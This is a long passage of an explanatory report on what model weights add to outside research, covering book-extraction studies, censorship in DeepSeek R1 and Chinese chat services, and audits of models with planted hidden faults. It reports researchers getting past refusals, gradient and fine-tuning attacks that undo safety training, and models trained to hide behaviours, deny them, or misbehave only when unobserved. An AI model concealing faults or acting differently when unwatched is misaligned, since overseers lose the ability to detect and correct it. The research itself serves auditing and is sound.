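The tester has to supply half of the text to obtain the other half, so high coverage does not mean that a reader could extract the whole book. Cooper and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 70B would produce all of *Harry Potter* by giving it the first few words and letting it continue from its own output, stepping in only at chapter breaks. It produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Their method searches for the most likely continuation without any randomness, so anyone with the same weights and settings can repeat the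 result. They call this an extreme case, unrepresentative of most of the other books they tested.

All 14 were models that simply continue a text, not chatbots, so the result left open whether a commercial product would do the same.

### Asking four closed models for the same books

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 had memorised books, using only the models' text output. They gave each model a sentence or two from the opening of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini and Grok did so, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get past the refusals.

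They then compared the output with the book and counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched it almost word for word and in the right order. This test was stricter than the usual standard for claiming extraction, which is 50 tokens, or about 38 words. The researchers needed a strict test because none of the four companies had disclosed whether its training data included these books, so they had to infer that from the match itself. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover the requests to continue, but not getting past the refusals.

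| Model | Refused at first | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also produced nearly all of *1984* and of two out-of-copyright books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. None of the models got past the opening of a novel published in July 2025, which the researchers had included as a check.

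Claude's 95.8% and Llama's 96.3% measure different things, because Llama received the true text before every passage it had to complete, while Claude received only the opening and then had to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. It is fairer to compare Claude's result with the copy of *Harry Potter* that Llama wrote from a few words.

The figures also can't be used to rank the four products. Ahmed and colleagues chose settings separately for each model to get as much text as they could, and mostly report the best single run. They say repeatedly that the results do not show which model memorised most or which is safest. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is especially hard to interpret because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. More intensive attempts recovered more text from it, so the low figure was partly a result of the refusal. A researcher can't tell from a refusal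 how much text a model has memorised.

The successes are also open to doubt in principle, because text from a company's server might come from a search tool or a stored file rather than from the weights. That seems unlikely here, because the output often drifted from the book after a chapter or so, and text from a stored file would not. This doubt doesn't apply to Llama, because Cooper and colleagues ran the model themselves.

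The closed study shows that products people were paying for could reproduce long passages of copyrighted books, which no experiment on Llama could have shown. The study will also be hard to repeat. On 9 September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues told the companies what they had found, and they waited 90 days before publishing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in the Claude app by the end of November, though the procedure still worked on some of the systems on 9 December.

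### What a full map would cost through an API

Suppose Ahmed and colleagues had wanted to map a closed model's memory of *The Great Gatsby* as thoroughly as Cooper and colleagues mapped Llama's. With the weights, this takes about 27,000 runs, one for each window of text, and each run gives an exact probability. The whole open-weight project used 394 days of GPU time for more than 3,000 experiments, or about three hours each.

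With text output alone, the researcher has to send each prefix repeatedly and watch for the suffix. As with any event that happens once in 1,000 replies, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3,000 queries. For the whole book, that makes

$$27{,}000 \times 3{,}000 = 81{,}000{,}000$$

queries. Each would send 50 tokens and receive 50. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, quotes OpenAI's prices for a fine-tuned GPT-4o as $3.75 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received. At those prices, mapping this one short novel would cost about $76,000, and mapping 200 books of the same length would cost about $15 million.

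A researcher could use fewer queries. A suffix is roughly 200 characters long, so testing every twentieth window would cover the book once, using about 4 million queries and missing some passages. Strongly memorised text also takes far fewer queries to find. If a suffix has a probability of 50%, five tries will turn it up 97% of the time. It takes many more to distinguish a passage with a probability of one in 1,000 from one that the model would never write. These estimates assume that a chatbot will continue a bare fragment of text, which chatbots often don't do.

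Most of the saving comes from token probabilities, which a company could provide without releasing the weights. An API that reported the probability of any chosen token, as GPT-3's once did, would let a researcher produce the full map in 27,000 queries. With an API that lists only the most likely next tokens, the researcher would need a separate query for each of the 50 tokens in a passage, or 1.35 million in total, and would have to leave out any passage with a token missing from the list.

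### How much of a memorised book can come out

Even with the weights, a researcher cannot prove that a model has memorised nothing of a book. In Llama 3.1 70B, tests with 50-token prefixes found memorised passages covering about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, while tests with 800-token prefixes found nearly 80%. A low score therefore shows only that one way of asking failed. But with the weights, the researcher can at least state how improbable each passage was after a given prefix, which a failed request to a chatbot does not reveal.

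In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show how much memorisation and extraction can differ. They replace the fixed threshold of 0.1% with a comparison between two books by the same author, one in Llama's training data and one published too late to be there. They remove quotations of older works from the later book, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, and find the highest probability the model assigns to any remaining passage. They count any passage in the older book with a higher probability as memorised, because predictability alone does not seem to explain it.

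By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would almost certainly come out word for word within 100,000 queries. A passage counted as memorised if the model's probability of producing it was at least about $10^{-21}$. At 1,000 queries a second, sampling a passage with that probability would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Nobody could find or extract such passages by sampling text from an API, so it is fair to ask whether they matter to anyone.

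The same paper explains why short matches are poor evidence of memorisation. OLMo 2's training text is public, so the researchers could check which Wikipedia passages it contained. The model reproduced 10-token endings of passages outside the training text about a quarter as often as endings of passages in it. Anyone who tested only the training passages would have counted every match as memorisation.

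This objection is central to a dispute about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole (2026)*, a study of 81 books and three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1. The study fine-tuned the models through APIs, and its highest figures suggest that they could then reproduce 85–90% of a book. Cooper argues that this measure is invalid. It counts matches of as few as five words, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages the model was supposed to recall. It also pools fragments from generated text about 100 times as long as the book.

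Cooper accepts that the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, so the dispute is about how much the models had memorised. Cooper has helped to develop competing measures and so is not neutral. But the most important criticism is easy to assess, because it is that the study did not run its full procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how many matches arise without memorisation. Cooper published the critique because people suing AI companies, or considering it, wanted to cite the study as evidence.

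### What courts need to know

Copyright cases about language models raise up to three issues: whether the developer could lawfully train on the work, whether the model is a copy of it, and whether the model's output is a copy. Extraction studies bear mainly on the last two. The output issue is simpler because a plaintiff can show the judge the text the model produced. Whether the model is a copy depends on what its weights contain, and courts have disagreed about that.

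In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had repeated lyrics by nine well-known writers largely word for word in answer to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court concluded that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was itself copying, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a summary of the decision. So a plaintiff may be able to prove that a model contains a copy of a work without seeing the weights, provided that the model recites the work readily. The appeal, now before a higher court in Munich, will probably depend on whether memorization counts as reproduction, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*.

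An English court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, and American courts have not yet decided the point, according to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026). They expect courts to settle on a practical test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. (Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases, including Meta and Anthropic.) Under such a test, the near-complete *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B would probably count, but the parts of *The Da Vinci Code* that are very hard to extract would not. Token probabilities measure ease of extraction better than text output does, because the expected number of tries needed to extract a passage is one divided by its probability.

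*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright (2026)* argues that a successful reconstruction does not by itself settle whether there has been copying in the legal sense. That seems right, and Cooper and colleagues also accept a developer could argue that the copy in its model is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. But a court applying the law to a particular book still needs to know what the model does with that book.

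A map of memorisation made from a model's weights is most useful in class actions. Many of the American lawsuits take this form, in which a few authors sue on behalf of all, and the law requires that the members' claims have enough in common. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost none of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, though both authors were plaintiffs in the same case against Meta. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorisation, because each book needs its own test. That conclusion helps defendants, while the results for *Harry Potter* help plaintiffs. Evidence from the four closed products could not have supported the conclusion about class actions, because it covers only 13 older books, which the researchers mostly chose because they expected to find them in the models.

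Plaintiffs have also needed evidence about products. In June 2025, two American judges ruled that training a language model can be fair use. Both noted, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, that the writers who sued had not convincingly shown that the models could output copies of their books. The experiments on Claude and the other three products came too late to be used in those cases.

The largest American case now awaiting a decision combines lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by authors, *The New York Times* and other publishers. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties asked for a ruling without trial, and that on 6 November the judge accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. One of them, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), argues that the court should look at what the models output under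 realistic conditions when deciding whether training was transformative, a finding that would favour fair use. A judge who agreed would give little weight to copies that only a determined researcher could find. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that an appeals court has meanwhile ruled against a legal research start-up that had copied material from the Westlaw database, but stressed that this was not a generative AI case.

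Neither extraction study measured realistic conditions, but OpenAI has offered evidence from records of how people use ChatGPT. Its expert found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in a sample of 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary of the company's brief. The figure comes from a party to the case, and the court has not ruled on it. It also depends on how long a match had to be and which works the expert looked for. A low rate is compatible with everything that Ahmed and colleagues found, because a product can have memorised almost all of a book even if hardly any of its users ever ask for it.

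Copyright law could also affect whether companies keep releasing weights. If a model is a copy of the books it has memorised, everyone who downloads it may receive an infringing copy, whereas a company that keeps its model behind an API distributes only the output. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, and courts can order infringing copies destroyed. The researchers see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, but developers' lawyers will notice that a potential plaintiff can search released weights window by window, but not a model behind an API.

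## DeepSeek R1: telling a model's censorship from its service's

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, for anyone to download. It also ran an app, which by 27 January was the most downloaded in Apple's App Store, according to Fortune (2025). People who asked the app about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, learned very little. Outsiders could use the weights to run R1 without the app and ask the same questions.

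### Where an answer can go missing

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before release (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). A company can censor at several points. Training text from a censored internet may lack certain facts. In later training, the developer can teach the model to refuse a question or recite the official position. Hidden instructions can tell the finished model to avoid a subject, and filters outside the model can reject a question or delete an answer that has already appeared on screen. People who download the weights get the effects of the training but not the instructions or filters.

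A little algebra shows how weights help with the credit assignment problem, that of telling which part of a service is responsible. Suppose that the model alone fails to answer a share $m$ of sensitive questions, and that the service blocks a share $f$ of those it would have answered. Users then fail to get an answer at the rate

$$T = m + (1-m)f.$$

If an outsider knows only that $T$ is 40%, almost any split between the model and the service could explain it. If she runs the weights and finds that $m$ is 10%, the service must be blocking a third of the remaining questions. If $m$ is 35%, it blocks only about 8% of them. The calculation requires testing the weights and the service with the same questions and the same version of the model.

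### Watching the services block answers

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the filters without using weights. In March 2025, they asked five Chinese chat services 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the traffic reaching their own computer to compare what the server sent with what the web page showed. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen service who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page ended up showing only a content warning.

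The table gives the share of questions that each service blocked at least once in the five attempts.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

DeepSeek's service was running V3, its general-purpose model, not R1. Out of 1,200 attempts, the service blocked 230. In another 36, V3 itself wrote a refusal beginning "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question". So the filters blocked about six times as many answers as the model refused, not counting answers that were misleading.

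Four of the services, including DeepSeek, blocked questions very consistently. Blocking of answers was much less consistent. Of the 349 questions whose answers were blocked at least once, only 29 had them blocked in all five attempts, since the model might use a sensitive word one time and not the next. Anyone who tried such a question only once could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Ablove and colleagues eventually got relevant answers to all the blocked questions by rewording them, which suggests that the models could discuss the subjects but the filters were stopping them.

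Black-box research can therefore sometimes solve the credit assignment problem. It worked here largely because several of the companies labelled their blocks in the data they sent to the browser, which they could stop doing at any time.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara had less success separating the model's censorship from the service's in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked R1, through DeepSeek's own API, to comment in Chinese on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles. The service returned an error for four topics and a blank response for eight. For another 72, R1's visible reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but its final answer contained none of them.

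To find out what R1 would have answered without interference, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to V3 and compared the two models' answers. But V3 is a different model with some censorship of its own, so a difference between the answers could not show that a filter had intervened. Running the R1 weights on the same topics would have been a more direct test, although running all 671 billion needs expensive hardware.

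### R1 without DeepSeek's service

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, examined R1 outside DeepSeek's service. They collected questions about China from Reddit and Twitter, and had GPT-4o write others. They removed any that American models flagged as unsafe, so that ordinary safety refusals would not count as political censorship, and kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 censored. Because the set contains only questions R1 censored, R1's 100% censorship rate on it does not measure how often R1 censors in general. The set is more useful for comparing languages and models.

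| Model and language | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models trained on R1's output, English | 0.3% or less |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B, English (clear refusals only) | 0.1% |

To estimate R1's own censorship rate more fairly, Naseh and colleagues generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on each of 86 topics, and two-thirds of those on the Great Leap Forward, the least censored topic. So much of R1's censorship was in its weights. Press tests had suggested the same, including one by Wired that Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally* describes.

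Outright refusals made up under 3% of the censored replies in the main set. In the rest, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and recited something favourable to the Chinese government, for example that Taiwan has always been part of China. Qiu and colleagues' keyword test would have counted many such answers as uncensored, because they still mention the topic, such as Taiwan. That may be one reason they found so much less censorship.

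The evidence points to later training as the main cause. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, so gaps in the original training text cannot easily explain why R1 censored far more. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Naseh and colleagues chose questions that R1 had failed. But R1 also summarised and translated articles that Chinese censors had deleted, with no sign of censorship, so it could handle the material when it wasn't asked about it directly. Naseh and colleagues also added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples. A small Qwen model trained on the mixture censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, so a developer would need very little censored text to produce a strong effect.

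Their most direct evidence about a service concerns QwQ, which hardly ever refused when they ran it themselves. They say the same model was much stricter on its official website, but they give no figures. None of these studies put the same questions to the same version of R1 both with and without DeepSeek's service, although researchers had everything they needed to do so in early 2025. The studies therefore cannot supply the $m$ and $f$ of the calculation above.

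### Finding the refusals and removing them

Having the weights also let researchers test what happens inside a model when it refuses. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, studied a version of R1 with 70 billion weights, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's output. In their sample, 96% of refusals came with an empty reasoning section. When they forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three. Missing reasoning was therefore a good sign of a refusal but seldom caused one by itself.

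Rager and colleagues found that this model refused to discuss a wide range of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, whereas Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of its replies. The two groups used different questions and rules for counting a refusal, but that hardly seems enough to explain such a large gap. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and try to settle the disagreement.

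Researchers have also changed refusals by adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs, without retraining it. In eight open-weight models, *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) identifies a pattern of activity whose strength correlates with refusal, with coefficients between 0.71 and 0.95. *Refusal Steering* (2025) applies a similar method to political questions in Chinese models. In one Qwen model, the method could remove political refusals while keeping refusals of dangerous requests. It could also make the model refuse to discuss politics at all, so a censor could use the same technique.

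Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 instead, using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics, and called the result R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues asked it all 10,030 questions and found no censorship. They then compared its answers to 600 of the questions with those of the original R1, prompted to reason before answering. GPT-4.1 judged the original's answer more accurate 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5% of the time. In one case, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen. The judges were language models and only chose the better of two answers, so the result does not show how often either model was wrong. But it does show that the absence of refusals is a poor test of whether users get true answers.

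Other developers have had mixed results. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the official slant. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model whose answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a model trained on its output whose answer was that there was evidence. The change is striking, but one answer does not show that the second model was free of censorship on other subjects.

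### When the company explains

Rager and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-weight version of R1-1776, first running a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. This copy still refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, but the uncompressed model refused none of them. Perplexity's official API refused in much the same way as the compressed copy, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the compressed version after evaluating only the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed the fault by 8 April 2025.

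The engineer's disclosure mattered because outsiders could not see which version the API was running. But they had already reproduced the fault on their own machines, so they did not have to rely on the company's explanation. Naseh and colleagues also tested R1-1776 through Perplexity's API, so their finding of no censorship applies to whatever version the company was serving at the time.

With closed models, outsiders depend much more on what the company says. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. Users could see that something had changed, but not whether xAI had retrained the model or rewritten its instructions. xAI then said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, and it started to publish its prompts. That explanation was consistent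 with the sudden focus on one subject, but outsiders could not test it by running Grok with the old and new prompts, or verify that the published prompt was the one in use.

Slower and subtler biases are harder to trace, because there may be no sudden change for a company to explain. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text scripted by the Chinese state. After 64,000 examples, its answers described China as democratic, while those of the model without this training described it as an autocracy. The researchers could not repeat the experiment on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. For Claude Sonnet, raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time. Researchers cannot tell from the outputs alone whether this is due to state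 media in the training text, later training, or the many other differences between Chinese and English writing about China.

Even the combined behaviour of a closed product can be difficult to measure. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) presents a system for tracking refusals over time, but the system could not query ChatGPT itself through an API. It instead tracked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and moderation tool, which may not behave as the app does.

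### Newer models, and what users meet

Later Chinese models still censor more in Chinese than in English. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how far models' answers agreed with Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. Its Chinese score was close to that of R1-0528, an updated version of R1 and the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI is hardly neutral, since its earlier announcement about DeepSeek quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". But independent researchers have found a similar difference between languages.

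Counting refusals can hide that difference. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), four Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese and 2% in English, for example by sending the user to official channels. Pan and Xu had also measured more than refusals when they put 145 political questions to nine models, 100 times each. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time in Chinese, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models they scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

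Ablove and colleagues found that Kimi's web service blocked 46% of their English questions, almost as many as in Chinese. Someone who tested only the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking in English might conclude that English speakers faced little censorship. The tests of the weights and the service used different versions and measures, so one figure cannot be subtracted from the other, but they show how badly a test of weights could mislead about a service.

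API tests can miss censorship as well. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history, which their API queries could not capture. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3 Max returned server errors to sensitive questions about Taiwan, probably because a filter blocked the questions before they reached the model. The paper acknowledges that its API tests could not fully separate the filter's effects from the model's.

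DeepSeek claims more than 600 million users for its app, according to RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*, and they see only what DeepSeek's filters let through. People also use DeepSeek's models through other companies' products, where those filters may be absent but the effects of DeepSeek's training remain unless someone has removed them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that companies serving the same open-weight models differ in speed, in how much text they accept and in how they report errors. It did not measure censorship, but a researcher who uses R1 through another company, instead of running it herself, still has to consider how that company's service might affect her results.

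## Audits of models with planted faults: what tools that need weights add

The researchers who tested DeepSeek R1 knew what to look for, because the subjects that China censors are well known. Someone auditing a new model often does not know what faults it has, if any. If she finds none, she cannot tell whether the model is sound or her method is weak. Researchers have tried to get round this by training faults into models on purpose. Since they know what the faults are, they can give auditors different kinds of access and count how often the auditors find the faults with each.

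### Two views of black-box audits

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or changing its code. Since an auditor cannot try every prompt, the result depends partly on her guesses about which ones matter. Ordinary test questions tend to miss backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

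An auditor who can only query a system cannot test its parts separately, so a filter may hide a fault that will return if the company removes the filter. She will also struggle to explain what she finds. She can change part of a prompt and see whether the answer changes, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such methods often pick out the wrong cause, and that a model's own account of its reasoning tends not to reflect how it reached its answer. Explanations matter legally because people in the European Union harmed by an automated decision may have a right to one.

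An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of searching by trial and error. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can expose what a model has learned to withhold, because a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of its safety training.

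Google took the opposite view in 2021, when it was lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a more careful case for black-box tests, which they consider the minimum that an auditor needs. The same training data or design can produce models that behave very differently, and only tests of the finished model show how it behaves. The same test also works on any model with the same kinds of input and output, so a regulator could use it on several companies' products and keep using it when one of them changed its design. Cen and Alur liken black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component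 as well.

Cen and Alur go too far when they say that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Perplexity evaluated one copy of R1-1776 but gave customers a compressed copy, which refused questions that the evaluated copy would answer. A model can also learn to behave well when its prompt suggests that someone is checking. But Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits have blind spots, such as the developer's intentions, and that auditors often need more, such as token probabilities. The two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be the minimum an audit needs without being enough. Neither paper measures how many more faults an auditor finds with the extra access.

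### Fifty-six models, each with a hidden fault

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what tools that need weights add to an audit. They trained copies of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, each to show one of 14 behaviours. One copy flattered every user, and another agreed with users who were wrong. Others tried to make users emotionally attached, or subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions.

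The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training the model either on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. Many of these models would admit the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger method. Combining the fourteen behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two methods of training against confession produced 56 models.

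The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this audit 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

Every set of tools included plain chat, in which the investigator could hold a conversation with the model and add to its system prompt. Most of the sets that went beyond chat added one tool. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and text completion gives it raw text to continue outside any conversation. Each of these three tools also came in a version with a second language model that wrote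 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

| Tools | What they require | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Ordinary chat access | 35.5% |
| Plain chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Ordinary chat access | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, no helper | Control over the format of the prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Control over the start of the reply | 51.6% |
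| User sampling with a helper | Control over whose turn the model writes | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper | Prompts with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The investigator also tried four other white-box tools. Steering pushed the model's internal activity towards confession, as researchers have steered Chinese models away from refusals. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, breaks the activity into features that people can label. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. The logit lens translates activity partway through the network into the words the model seems likely to produce.

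The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had faults planted with documents and the weaker training against confession. They made little difference when the faults were planted with conversations instead. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. These gains and losses almost cancel out, but steering towards honesty lowers the overall average. The published figures imply that the other four tools together did about 3 points better than plain chat.

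Results for individual models varied far more than these averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. Plain chat exposed this in one run out of 16, the sparse autoencoder in eight and the activation oracle in 14, while prefilling and text completion with a helper each exposed it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped expose this, but user sampling with a helper did, because the model started inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

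Flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding showed up in ordinary replies, and auditors reliably found them just by chatting with the model. Users would encounter these planted faults more often than the others, so research on them may need no special access.

### What the comparison leaves open

The three best tools count as black-box only under a broad definition. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses the term for any technique that inputs tokens and samples the ones that follow, including "non-standard affordances" such as continuing a half-written user message. Sheshadri and colleagues describe plain chat, without these extras, as similar to what most APIs offer. A chat API puts markers around a customer's message to separate the user's turn from the model's. Text completion needs a prompt without these markers, and user sampling needs one that ends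 with the marker for a new user turn. OpenAI's original GPT-3 API accepted raw text, so Abid and colleagues could have the model continue an unfinished sentence.

An auditor with only plain chat could therefore have used only the tools in the first two rows of the table. But a company could offer all three controls through an API, so she would not have needed the weights to do better. It is also unclear how much the controls contributed, because they gave no benefit without a helper, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a helper that wrote ordinary chat messages. Much of the gain may have come from trying dozens of varied prompts at once, which any customer with a script can do.

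The white-box tools had no helper, and three of the five returned readings from the same 50 general questions regardless of what the investigator wanted to look into. It is fairer to compare them with the black-box tools that also lacked a helper. Those did no better than plain chat either.

The investigator also used its tools badly. It never tried text completion without a helper in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder gave a good clue by showing features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles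 and code.

The way the researchers planted the faults mattered at least as much as the tools. Text completion with a helper succeeded about 85% of the time on models trained on documents, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own fault may well reproduce them when asked to write a document. On models trained on conversations with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of planted fault most resembles the faults of future commercial models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a narrow loyalty, and black-box audits missed it.

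Even the success of the black-box tools depended on open weights. Sheshadri and colleagues could plant the faults, train the models not to confess them and compare both kinds of tool because Meta had released Llama's weights. A fine-tuning API might have let them plant some of the faults, but it would not have let them read the models' internal activity or publish the 56 models for others to test.

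### Tools that train the model further

Casper and colleagues' case also rests on gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning, and *AuditBench* tested neither. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning in *Introspection Adapters*. They took about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 with known planted behaviours and trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each version describe its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to the *AuditBench* models, which had not been used to train it. The investigator found 59% of the hidden behaviours with the adapter, compared with 53% with the best black-box tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool.

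The lead over black-box tools may not hold. Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the training data for half of their models, retrained them and repeated their experiments, and their best black-box tool now scores 58.0%. Shenoy and colleagues' comparison probably predates that correction. Their adapter also works best on faults that were added to the starting model, rather than ones it already had. In a test of two behaviours, the adapter revealed them in 8–10% of replies when they were already in the starting model and in 22–26% when they were added later. It is therefore more useful for checking an altered copy of Llama than for checking Llama itself.

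Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, rely on the idea that a model that already has a bad habit should need less training to show it openly. They trained five small Qwen models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. In that situation, one of them, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten attacks using prefilling or invented characters failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on blatant examples of the bad behaviour, but let only 5% of the weights change. The models with the hidden habit learned the behaviour faster than the controls.

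To compare different behaviours, they divide the result of this restricted training by the result of unrestricted training:

$$R = \frac{e(M_p)}{e(M_1)},$$

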